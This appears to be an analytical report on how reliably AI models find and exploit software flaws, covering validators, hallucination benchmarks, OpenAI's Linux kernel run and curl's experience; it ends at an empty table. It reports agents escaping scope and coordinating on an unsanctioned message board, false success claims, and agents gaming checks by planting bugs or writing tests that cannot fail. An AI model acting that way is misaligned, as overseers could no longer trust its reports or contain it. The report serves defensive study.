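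The security firm TrendAI expects criminals to increasingly delegate entire intrusions to AI systems in 2027, according to IT-Online's *Security threats to look out for in 2027* (2026). TrendAI cites an FBI case from November 2026 in which the attack framework ARTEX took an attacker from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Any increase in delegation would make the forecast correct, and TrendAI does not predict how often such intrusions will succeed.

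AISI expects that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, may match the Astra models' hacking ability in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. On its shorter tasks, AISI found the open-weight GLM-5.2 comparable to the best closed models from four months earlier, and Lyptus measured a lag of 5.7 months. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so similar lags would mean open-weight models match it in early 2027, provided the lags also hold for attacks on whole networks. An attacker could then train such a model further, using working exploits as the reward.

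### What a longer horizon says about errors

As a model's time horizon grows, its failure rate on tasks of a fixed length falls, but how fast it falls depends on how sharply success declines with task length. A longer horizon does not by itself mean that errors are disappearing, because a model still fails one in five tasks at its 80% horizon, whether that horizon is 16 minutes or eight hours.

Suppose each doubling of the horizon halves the odds of failure on a given task. On a task at its 80% horizon, a model fails once for every four successes. After one doubling it fails once for every eight, and after five doublings once for every 128, which is just under 1% of attempts. Five doublings take almost two years at 4.7 months each, or more than three years at eight months each. If success declined more gently with task length, the same improvement would take longer. AISI cannot determine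 how steeply success declines for the newest models because its tasks are too short to show where their reliability drops.

Testing successive models on the same tasks gives more direct evidence. According to AISI figures in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from Britain's science department, models succeeded at apprentice-level security tasks less than 9% of the time in 2023 and around 50% of the time in 2025. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of complete attacks, in which a model also has to recover from its own intermediate failures. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 59%. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none of the scenarios in the same benchmark, though the scoring may have changed between the two evaluations.

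Failures do become rarer, but a model that fails 41% of the time is far from dependable. Irregular also tested the models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any at the top level, "elite". The unbroken run of successes on Zero Energy therefore seems to reflect that one network more than a general level of reliability.

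Newer models also miss fewer flaws. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that XBOW found Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. This is a relative reduction, so if Opus 4.6 had missed half of the flaws, Mythos Preview would still have missed 29%.

None of these success rates distinguishes failures that a model reports from failures that it presents as successes. If a model failed on a fifth of its tasks but reported every failure, an attacker could let it work alone and move on after each one. If it claimed to have broken in every time, the attacker would have to check everything it reported.

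### When a model learns to satisfy the check

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, and a model can sometimes pass without doing the task. The flag in a hacking challenge is meant to prove a break-in, but a model may find it in an exposed file or look up a published solution. A grader that only compares text gives full marks either way, and training would then reinforce the shortcut. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) cites work by Milner and colleagues, who read agents' logs to tell real exploitation from these shortcuts. The paper uses flaws whose solutions were not public.

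Even a grader that marks every answer correctly can fail to penalize made-up ones. *Beyond Success Rate* allows three submissions per challenge. This does little harm in a test of skill, but as a training reward it would teach a model that it can submit two false claims without losing any reward.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* recounts METR's finding that agents with an impossible task had looked for a way out and ended up working together on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope 48.2% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0.0%.

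The drop to zero suggests that developers can correct this kind of behaviour within one generation of models. But going out of bounds is different from lying about the result, and a good score on a test may not carry over to real work. SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber* reports that in half of Apollo Research's tests for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.5 remarked that it was being tested.

The same article reports a result that counts against the view that better models fabricate less. On a task designed to be impossible, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time, compared with 7 to 10% for earlier models. GPT-5.5 is one of the two models that rose far above AISI's trends, so false claims on that task became more common even as hacking ability improved. A single task is weak evidence, though, and later models may do better.

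Defenders were still receiving false claims of working exploits in autumn 2026. After the developers of the programming language PHP released patches on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared that didn't work and were probably written by AI, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. Some may have come from old or cheap models, so they are weak evidence about the best ones.

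Reinforcement learning may have caused the rise in GPT-5.5's false claims, but comparing successive models can't show this because they differ in too many ways. A developer could test it by training two copies of one model on the same exploit tasks, penalizing only one for false claims, and then giving both copies tasks that have no solution.

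## The case that automatic checking matters more than the model's error rate

A third argument is that an attack can run unattended even if the model often makes false claims, as long as a validator, a check outside the model, throws them out. The attacker then needs neither a truthful model nor a person to check its work, only a model that succeeds now and then. People who expect fabrication to last and people who expect training to remove it both assume that frequent false claims would rule out such an attack.

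On this view, a model's errors only raise the cost of each success. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a confirmed success costs c/p on average. A model that succeeds one time in ten therefore costs ten times as much per success as one that never fails, but someone who sees only the confirmed successes can't tell the two apart. This argument holds only if the automatic checker is right and failed attempts do no harm beyond the money spent on them.

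### Evidence that a program can test

In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt explained how XBOW builds validators. He is a New York University professor who develops AI agents for the company. He began with the hope that models will stop reporting imaginary flaws once they can run commands and test their own ideas, but testing doesn't help an agent that misreads the result. One agent ran a command to read the target's password file, but a quoting mistake made it read the one on its own machine.

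XBOW therefore asks the agent for evidence and checks it with ordinary code. The simplest evidence is a planted secret, which works like the flag in a hacking challenge. The tester hides a long random string where no outsider should be able to see it, and an agent that returns the string has almost certainly got past a barrier. On the invoice website, a tester could put such a string in one customer's invoice and log the agent in as another customer. If the agent returns the string, the access check is missing.

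Other checks test for an effect that anyone can see from outside. For example, some flaws let an attacker craft a link that starts on a trusted website and sends the visitor somewhere else. To prove such a flaw, the agent supplies the link, and XBOW's program opens it in a browser and confirms that it starts on the target's site and ends on a domain that XBOW controls. This check doesn't depend on how the agent found the flaw. Dolan-Gavitt sorts the checks by how much access the tester needs and how much work each check takes to set up.

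| Check | Needs the target's cooperation | Setup | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret planted in files, a database or an internal server | Yes | Automatic | Scanning many open-source programs |
| Secret planted in another user's or an administrator's account | Yes | By hand | Searching one chosen target |
| Effect visible from outside, such as a redirected browser | No | Automatic | Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws |
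| Indirect signs that the agent read a file or ran code | No | Automatic | Bug bounties, with somewhat more false reports |

A designer can make any of these checks stricter, but a stricter check also rejects some real flaws. To check whether an agent can read files on a server, XBOW could ask it for a request that returns one standard file. More false reports would pass this check, because the agent might get a convincing copy of the file some other way. XBOW could instead require a program that returns any file the tester names. Fewer false reports would pass, but the check would also reject a real flaw that exposes only some of the files.

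XBOW used its validators on web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. It planted secrets and ran each of four kinds of attack 100 times on each application. By the time of the talk it had reported 174 flaws and had a backlog of about 650 more. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was finding the people responsible for the software and sending them the reports.

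### Why rare flaws produce mostly false reports

Validators have such a large effect because flaws are rare. Dolan-Gavitt illustrated this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, somebody who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick.

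Suppose a large program has 100,000 functions, the small blocks that make up its code, and 100 of them contain a flaw. A model flags 80 of the flawed functions and 1% of the 99,900 sound ones, which makes 999 false alarms. The model has classified about 99% of the functions correctly, but only 80 of its 1,079 reports, about 7%, are real.

In general, if a share b of the functions is flawed, and the model flags a share r of the flawed functions and a share f of the sound ones, then

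precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

A validator that passes a share v of the real reports and a share w of the false ones changes this to

precision = brv / (brv + (1 − b)fw)

so the ratio of real to false reports rises by a factor of v/w. If the validator passes 95% of the real reports and 0.1% of the false ones, that factor is 950. Of the 80 real reports 76 survive, and of the 999 false ones about one does.

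| | Real flaws reported | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| Model with half as many false alarms | 80 | 500 | 14% |
| Model with a validator that passes 0.1% of false reports | 76 | 1 | 99% |
| Model with a validator that passes 5% of false reports | 76 | 50 | 60% |

To reach 99% without a validator, the model would have to raise a false alarm on only one sound function in 95,000 instead of one in 100. Training might eventually achieve that rate, but a program that looks for a planted string can do the same job today.

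The validator discards four real flaws and cannot recover the 20 that the model never flagged. Precision also falls as software improves. If earlier searches had left only 10 flaws in the 100,000 functions, the same model and validator would deliver about eight real flaws for every false one, a precision of 88%.

### A second model as the check

Many flaws have no convenient place to plant a secret. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gives part of the checking to another AI agent. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the eight-stage harness the company used to search its own code after Anthropic gave it access to Mythos Preview.

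1. Recon: an agent maps the code and lists the places where an attacker might get in.
2. Hunt: around fifty agents at a time each look for one type of flaw in one area, and they can compile and run test code.
3. Validate: a separate agent rereads the code and tries to disprove each finding.
4. Gapfill: the harness sends agents back to areas that they covered thinly.
5. Dedupe: the harness merges findings that have the same cause.
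6. Trace: agents check whether input from an outsider can actually reach the flaw.
7. Feedback: reachable flaws become new search tasks in the other programs that use the faulty code.
8. Report: an agent writes up each finding in a fixed format.

Cloudflare added the third stage because a model asked to find bugs will report some even when the code has none. The validating agent works from a different prompt and can't add findings of its own, so its only task is to disprove another agent's. Cloudflare found this far more effective than telling one agent to be careful. It also recommends running the validating agent on a different model, which makes sense because two agents on the same model often fail together.

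An agent that argues about code is still a weaker check than a program that looks for a planted string. Dolan-Gavitt concluded in 2025 that language models could not yet validate their own findings. He thought this might change, since Google and OpenAI had just won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that checked their own work. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), published a month after the first account, adds checks that don't use a model. Ordinary code confirms that the files named in a finding exist. Every confirmed finding also needs a proof of concept that runs on the original code, and Cloudflare treats a finding without one as fake.

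By June 2026 the harness had produced 20,799 candidate flaws, of which about 12,057, or 58%, survived validation. These went to a second system, running on a different model, along with findings from another harness, for a total of 13,841. The second system set aside 5,442 as duplicates and another 1,154 as low-risk or filed against the wrong code, which left 7,245 for Cloudflare's engineers.

The counts show how much the filters removed but not how often they were right, so the 58% isn't a measure of precision. Some of the candidates that dropped out were duplicates or needed a person to reproduce them, and many of those that remained were duplicates too. Cloudflare doesn't claim a figure for missed flaws.

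Cloudflare concludes that the harness matters more than the model, which it treats as a replaceable part. Its results only partly support this. The share of findings that failed initial validation fell from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare credits to an improvement in the harness: better background information from the recon stage. But when Cloudflare ran other leading models in the harness it used for Mythos Preview, they found many of the same bugs and stopped without combining them into a working exploit, which Mythos Preview could do. A better harness could filter the other models' findings, but the harness didn't get them to build a working exploit, the step an attacker needs most.

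### OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel

In the largest demonstration so far, OpenAI's security team searched the Linux kernel in mid-October 2026 for flaws that let an ordinary user of a machine gain root, which means full control over it. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the team found and repaired 948 such flaws for $1.2 million in model usage. OpenAI released the model the next day as GPT-6 Cyber.

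The first agents picked 5,034 targets in the kernel to examine, with about 2.8 million lines of code, or 7% of the total, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI: su IA encontró 948 exploits de privilegios en Linux*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* describes what followed. Within 12 hours, a second group of agents had gone through that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws, far more than OpenAI's researchers could review by hand. Other agents then tried to trigger each one inside an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that they could crash and restart. In 30 hours they reproduced 1,724, or 74.7%.

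Next, agents tried to exploit the most promising flaws on machines with the usual desktop Linux protections switched on. They produced 1,169 working exploits that gained root, and 291 proofs of concept for flaws that leak information. Many of the exploits used the same flaw as another. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* explains that OpenAI grouped them by the repair each one needed, which left 948 distinct flaws. The whole run cost $1,213,430, or just under $1,280 per distinct flaw.

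| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents report possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Agents reproduce them in virtual machines | 1,724 |
| Agents build exploits that gain root | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

Security researchers still review every exploit, repair and severity rating before OpenAI sends anything to the kernel's developers. But a defender needs that review more than an attacker does, because a bad repair or a useless report wastes the time of people whose help the defender needs.

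The checks also caught less fabrication than one might expect. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* reports that only 3% of the remaining findings came from incorrect analysis by the model. If "remaining" means the 584 candidates that the agents couldn't reproduce, the model was wrong about 18 of them. The other 566 or so failed for different reasons, and some may be real flaws that the agents failed to trigger. If all 566 are real, the reproduction step passed only about 75% of the real flaws, well below the 95% in the worked example.

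Even on the least favourable reading, three in four of the model's first reports were right, compared with 7% for the hypothetical model. The validators made the list trustworthy, but it was already fairly good before they checked it, so the Linux run is awkward evidence for the view that checking matters most.

The model's own ability also accounts for most of the growth in the number of exploits. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 exploits for $513,690, or about $3,100 each, ENTER.CO reports. Both models used the same research harness, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The newer model found more than five times as many flaws, at well under half the price. The kernel changed between July and October, so the comparison isn't perfect, but a difference this large probably comes from the model. To find out how much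 the checking contributes, OpenAI would have to run the same model with the validators switched off.

In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful root exploits. Human reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through a different zero-day from the one the agent was supposed to use. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI then tightened its instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the right flaw. The 20 were errors for OpenAI, which would have attached each exploit to the wrong repair, but they did gain root and would have served an attacker just as well. Whether a result counts as false therefore depends on what its user wants, and a validator tests only what its designers specified.

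OpenAI also tried the system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a contest in which Google invites researchers to attack Linux kernels, including one with two frequently attacked components switched off. This contest also uses a planted secret, a flag that contestants must steal to begin a submission, according to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference. In 112 hours, the agents produced 21 exploits that gained root, at a total cost of $32,936, or about $1,570 each. Google had accepted 26 zero-day exploits of this kind from all contestants in 2026. OpenAI estimates that its 21 would earn about $1.5 million if Google accepted them. Its estimate that the 948 exploits would be worth $18.9 million to $66.3 million at other contests is more hypothetical, since no contest would pay the same prize 948 times.

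Nearly all of these figures come from OpenAI, which sells the model, but there is some outside confirmation. Linux developers had repaired 61 of the flaws by the time OpenAI finished its ten-day analysis, so at least those were real. Separately, the model found 81 new Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that 588 of the 948 Linux flaws were previously unknown.

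### Flaws that no simple program can recognise

The Linux kernel suits this method unusually well because a short program can check whether an ordinary user has gained root. Linux's developers have also begun to write down which boundaries they expect the kernel to defend. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, explains that unstated assumptions about these boundaries had been causing confusion in bug reports.

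Most business software has no such document. Dolan-Gavitt names two types of flaw that are inherently hard to validate automatically: missing access checks, as on the invoice website, and flaws in business logic, where the program runs as written but the result breaks a rule of the business. Suppose a shop's website lets a customer use the same refund code twice. Nothing crashes and nobody gains root, so a validator can't spot the problem unless somebody has given it the rule that a code should work only once.

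Planting secrets by hand solves part of this. In Redmine, a project management program, testers put secrets where XBOW's agent should not have been able to look, and the agent found a way around the access rules. Dolan-Gavitt's rule of thumb is that the method works for flaws that reveal confidential information. The double refund reveals none, so there is no place to put a secret. Even when there is a place, a person has to choose it separately for every application.

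An automatic check can also pass an agent that has found no flaw. Some home storage devices let users read any file on the device through a web page, by design. An agent can use that feature to fetch a planted secret and pass the check. Dolan-Gavitt lists this kind of "intended behavior" as an exception to the zero false positives promised in his title.

The exception hardly matters to an attacker, who can use a way in whether or not the manufacturer intended it. The missing rules matter less too, because an attacker who can read other customers' invoices doesn't need a policy document to know that the data is worth stealing. Validation is therefore somewhat easier for attackers than for defenders when the goal is clear, such as stealing a database or gaining root access.

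### When the model games the check

Models take shortcuts past validators, just as they do past graders in tests. Dolan-Gavitt described three that his agents found in one validator meant to confirm that an attacker could run code in a visitor's browser on the target's website. First, the programmers forgot to check what kind of address the agent supplied, so the agent submitted one that was itself code and never touched the target. Second, they had switched off one of the browser's safeguards, and the agent used the gap to rewrite the browser's history. The third shortcut worked because the validator accepted a message in the browser's log as proof.

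Cloudflare saw another form of the same behaviour when some of its agents edited the source code to make their exploits work, then reported the bugs they had created. Others wrote tests that could not fail, such as one showing that a command for running programs runs programs. Cloudflare therefore runs each proof of concept on an untouched copy of the code, and requires an agent to state who the attacker is and which boundary the flaw crosses before it can file a finding.

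In the base-rate calculation, such tricks raise w, the share of false reports that pass. If w rises from 0.1% to 5%, precision drops from 99% to 60%. Retrying makes a weak model productive, but it also gives false reports more chances to pass. If an agent attacks a program with no flaws 100 times and produces a false report each time, a validator that passes 0.1% of false reports will let at least one through with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%.

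The planted secret is the hardest check to fool, because a long random string is nearly impossible to guess. Checks that need no cooperation from the target are easier to fool, and all three of Dolan-Gavitt's examples involved such a check. He and Cloudflare each repaired their checks after noticing the tricks, which suggests that people who read the logs can manage the problem. An attacker who leaves the system unattended may not notice a new trick for a while.

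### Checking an attack on someone else's system

XBOW, Cloudflare and OpenAI all ran their main searches on software they could copy, restart and fill with secrets. An attacker can do the same with any software that is free to download or for sale. All 948 Linux exploits target software of this kind.

An exploit that works on the attacker's copy can still fail on the victim's machine, which may run another version or have different settings. The Linux exploits also require the attacker to have an account on the machine already, but they make any way of getting one far more valuable. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI warns that an ordinary account on a system without the latest patches should count as equivalent to root if the attacker is well resourced.

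Automatic checking helps less against a company's own website, because the attacker has neither a copy nor the source code. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws in tests without source code. No validator can recover the flaws it missed. The attacker also can't plant anything beforehand, so only the checks that need no cooperation remain, and these let more false reports through for the most serious types of flaw. Each check is also an attack on a live system, which the defenders may notice.

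Suppose a share q of the model's reports is real, and the attacker tries them one by one. A real one succeeds, while a false one sets off an alarm with probability a. If nothing happens, the attacker moves on to the next report. The chance of getting in before an alarm is

q / (q + (1 − q)a)

On a private copy a is zero, so the attacker always succeeds eventually, however small q is. This is the simplest form of the argument for validators. The model's error rate matters again once failures have consequences. If a is 20% and 7% of the reports are real, as in the base-rate example, the attacker gets in before an alarm only about 28% of the time. If 75% are real, roughly the share that OpenAI's agents reproduced, the figure is 94%.

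Some steps inside a victim's network, such as trying a stolen password, are nearly as easy to check as a planted secret. But a defender can set up a decoy server that accepts the password, so the check passes even though the attacker has gained nothing.

Exaggerated claims, like those Claude made to the GTG-1002 attackers about public information, are harder to catch because no short program can tell whether a document is secret or valuable. The attacker has to have someone read the document or rely on a model's assessment.

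## Whether models now fabricate less, in factual answers and in flaw reports

How far an attacker can rely on a model's assessment depends on how often the model still makes things up, and measurements of that seem to disagree. In a 2026 test of factual knowledge that allowed it to decline any question, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 86% of the questions it didn't get right. Yet when researchers had the same model search real software for flaws, only 6.5% of its security reports were false. The first percentage excludes the questions the model got right, while the second is a share of all its security reports, which explains some but not all of the gap.

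### What a hallucination rate of 86% means

The 86% is a score on AA-Omniscience, a test with questions on business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and science. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set out to measure whether a model recalls facts and also whether it holds back when it doesn't know them. The model has to answer from memory, without searching the web. Its answer can be correct, partly correct or incorrect, or it can decline to give one. The hallucination rate is

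incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + declined)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining. Suppose two models each give 20 wrong answers to 100 questions. One gets 40 right and declines the other 40, so its rate is 20 out of 60, or 33%. The other gets 70 right and declines 10, so its rate is 20 out of 30, or 67%. The second model gives more correct answers and the same number of wrong ones, but its hallucination rate is twice as high.

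A model can also get a very low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. In one ranking by Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%.

The company therefore also publishes a net score from −100 to 100, which adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores the rest. If a is the share of questions that a model answers correctly and h is its hallucination rate, the net score is

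100 × (a − (1 − a)h)

This is the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence threshold of 50%.

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at the time, 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer, was 86%. It must therefore have answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, for a net score of about 20. Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate in the same ranking, 17%.

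In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a new version of the test without the questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Carbon is next at 11%. For each model in the table below, Artificial Analysis or others have reported two of the figures, and the rest follow from the formula.

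| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (older version of the test) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 93% |

The last column treats partly correct answers as if the model had declined to answer. It is the equivalent of precision for factual answers, so it is the one to compare with flaw reports. By this measure, GPT-5.5 was wrong in 39% of its answers, which is bad but far below 86%.

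Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it gives a wrong answer to roughly two-thirds of the questions it doesn't get right. Carbon usually declines those questions, and Argon declines even more readily. Argon isn't among the top three on net score, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%, and it must decline about half of the questions.

When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. A year later the best score was 54 on a harder set of questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so the models don't seem to have improved by memorising the public ones. Fabrication in factual answers has therefore fallen a good deal, but only in models whose developers got them to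 decline to answer. Fable 5.1 leads on knowledge but doesn't have that habit.

### When the model has to cite a source

Short questions are not much like an agent's work, in which each step builds on earlier ones. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested model must cite a source for every factual claim.

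An automatic judge then takes up to five claims from each response, finds the cited source and reads its full text. A claim counts as a hallucination if the model got the source wrong or if the source doesn't support the claim. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for packages and functions that don't exist and counts the whole response as a hallucination if it finds any.

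| Model | Hallucination rate without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9% | |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Within each company's range, larger and newer models hallucinated less. All of these models are older than Mythos Preview, so the rates are no more current than the start of 2026. They are also slightly imprecise. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human readers 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, compared with 92.5% agreement between the two readers. Errors of that size can't account for the difference between 60% and 30%.

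With web search, the models mostly stopped inventing papers but continued to misdescribe real ones. On the research questions, Opus 4.5 got the source itself wrong for 38.6% of its claims without search and 7.0% with it. The share of its claims that the source didn't support was still 29.5% with search, down from 83.9% without. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, that share fell from 73.8% to 51.6%.

A flaw report can likewise name a function that doesn't exist, which a check like Cloudflare's catches at once, or it can misstate what a real function does. If the pattern in *HalluHard* holds for flaw reports, giving a model access to the code should nearly eliminate invented functions but leave a fair number of misreadings.

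More reasoning did not always help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with reasoning off to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium effort, and fell to 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed near 45% at every setting. Fan and colleagues point out that models which reason more also write longer answers with more claims, and each extra claim is another chance to be wrong.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer also turned up again later in the conversation, because the model reads its own earlier answers and builds on them. In programming conversations, however, models hallucinated less in later turns. Those conversations usually began with a request to build something and narrowed to fixing a single function, which left less room for invention.

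In a separate set of 350 short questions, the models were more likely to decline to answer about fictitious paintings and papers than about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data contains a little about an obscure paper, so a guess has some chance of being right. Models may likewise guess when code looks a little like a known flaw, which would fit XBOW's account of why they report imaginary flaws.

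### How many reported flaws are real

Lbath and colleagues collected published figures on how many AI-reported flaws were real. Three of the figures seem to show a steady rise.

| System | Date | Share that was real | Who judged | What happened before the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW's agent | June 2025 | 72% of 886 reports | The companies that received the reports | XBOW's staff reviewed every report before sending it |
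| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 90.6% of 1,752 findings | Independent security firms | The firms assessed only some of the findings |
| A harness running DeepSeek V4 Pro | October 2026 | 94.5% of roughly 100 reports | The researchers' own review | The model threw out findings it no longer believed |

By June 2025, XBOW had sent 1,060 reports to bug bounty programs on the platform HackerOne, and the programs had reached a verdict on 886. Between 60% and 77% of all the reports were real, depending on how many of the undecided ones were. That range reflects the combined work of XBOW's agent, validators and staff, so the share was presumably lower among the agent's unfiltered reports.

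The 90.6% figure for Mythos Preview is the best supported of the three because the judges had no obvious stake in the answer. But Anthropic had announced thousands of serious findings by then, and the rate could be different among those nobody had assessed. The judges also weren't the software's maintainers, who sometimes take a stricter view of what counts as a security flaw.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) report the 94.5% in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*. They used DeepSec, an open-source harness, on an open-source program they call Conduit, which passes requests to language models. Nobody had published the flaws, so the models couldn't have learned about them from public reports. A simple text search picked out about 150 files that seemed likely to contain flaws. The model investigated these files and wrote its reports. In a fresh session, the same model then reviewed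 each report and discarded the ones it now classified as wrong.

The researchers began their review only after that. They merged reports of the same flaw, checked each one against the source code and tried to confirm it with a proof of concept. Their review was strict in that they counted a report as false if they couldn't settle whether it was true or if the proof of concept couldn't go ahead.

Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and software this way, twice each. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best result, at 94.5%, and MiniMax-M3 had the worst, at 65.5%. DeepSeek's result also rests on only about six false reports over two runs, so its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol (94.1%) and GPT-5.5 (93.5%) is not meaningful.

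There are further reasons not to treat the three figures as a trend. Lbath and colleagues also list RepoAudit, a code-checking agent. Maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs it reported in May 2025, a month before XBOW's 72%. RepoAudit needed more help from people, but it shows that precision above 90% was possible in 2025 with the right target and enough preparation. The three systems in the table were also run on different code and assessed by different judges, and a comparison over time would need both to be the same.

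### Five confirmed flaws that became one

According to Lbath and colleagues, only about 5% of the vulnerability reports that developers received in 2025 for curl, which runs on billions of devices, were valid. In January 2026 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of its bug bounty. According to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, he was still complaining about poor AI-written reports at the start of that year.

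By May his view had changed. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg describes a flood of high-quality reports from researchers who use AI well. Scans with three AI tools had also led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of those bugs were confirmed vulnerabilities.

Part of that period falls in 2025, when nearly all outside reports were worthless. AI tools were therefore finding real bugs in curl while other people were sending in AI-written nonsense about it. The 5% reflects the behavior of people who pasted a chatbot's answer into a form hoping for a reward more than it reflects what models could do in 2025. Better models probably did help, but curl had since stopped paying rewards, so the reports would have improved somewhat without them.

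In the same post, Stenberg describes how someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl for him. It went through 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was an ordinary bug. According to the report, the system had checked every candidate against the source code before recording it, so the four findings that the team rejected had passed that check.

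The report also contained about twenty bugs that the model did not call vulnerabilities, and almost none of those were false. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing and that earlier tools had produced more fixes, though he admitted that those tools had more and easier bugs to find. curl is also one of the most heavily examined programs of its kind. Precision falls as flaws become rarer, so a precision of one in five on curl is compatible with 90.6% across many other programs, but five reports are too few to conclude much more.

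A larger sample arrived on 5 November 2026, after the curl project signed up for OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source programs for flaws. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that this first delivery contained 45 supposed vulnerabilities, each with a way to reproduce it and many with a suggested fix.

| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability, of low severity | 5 |
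| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report had the matter backwards, and its suggested repair would have created the very flaw it warned about.

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but only 5 (11%) described a real vulnerability. Stenberg said the reports were high in quality but far too often described bugs as vulnerabilities. He added that curl had recently tightened its criteria for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have qualified a few months earlier. Even so, 11% was below the average for the reports curl had received in 2026. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the scanner's reports, compared with about 43% of the others that year.

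The reproductions didn't prevent this, because running one shows that curl misbehaves but not that an attacker gains anything from it. The maintainers to whom Galea Curmi and Wilde reported flaws also thought the models usually rated flaws as more serious than they were. The models can't always detect the other safeguards that keep a flaw from doing harm.

At the other extreme, Lbath and colleagues cite a 97% confirmation rate at wolfSSL, which makes an encryption library. The gap between 11% and 97% is probably due more to the state of the code and the maintainers' standards than to the models.

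For an attacker, the 11% is a better measure than the 91%, because a bug that gives no access is as useless for a break-in as one that doesn't exist. An attacker might still have some use for a documented shortcoming.

### One model, four error rates

GPT-5.5 appears in several of these measurements, so it can show how much the task matters when the model stays the same.

| Task | False results |
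|---|---|
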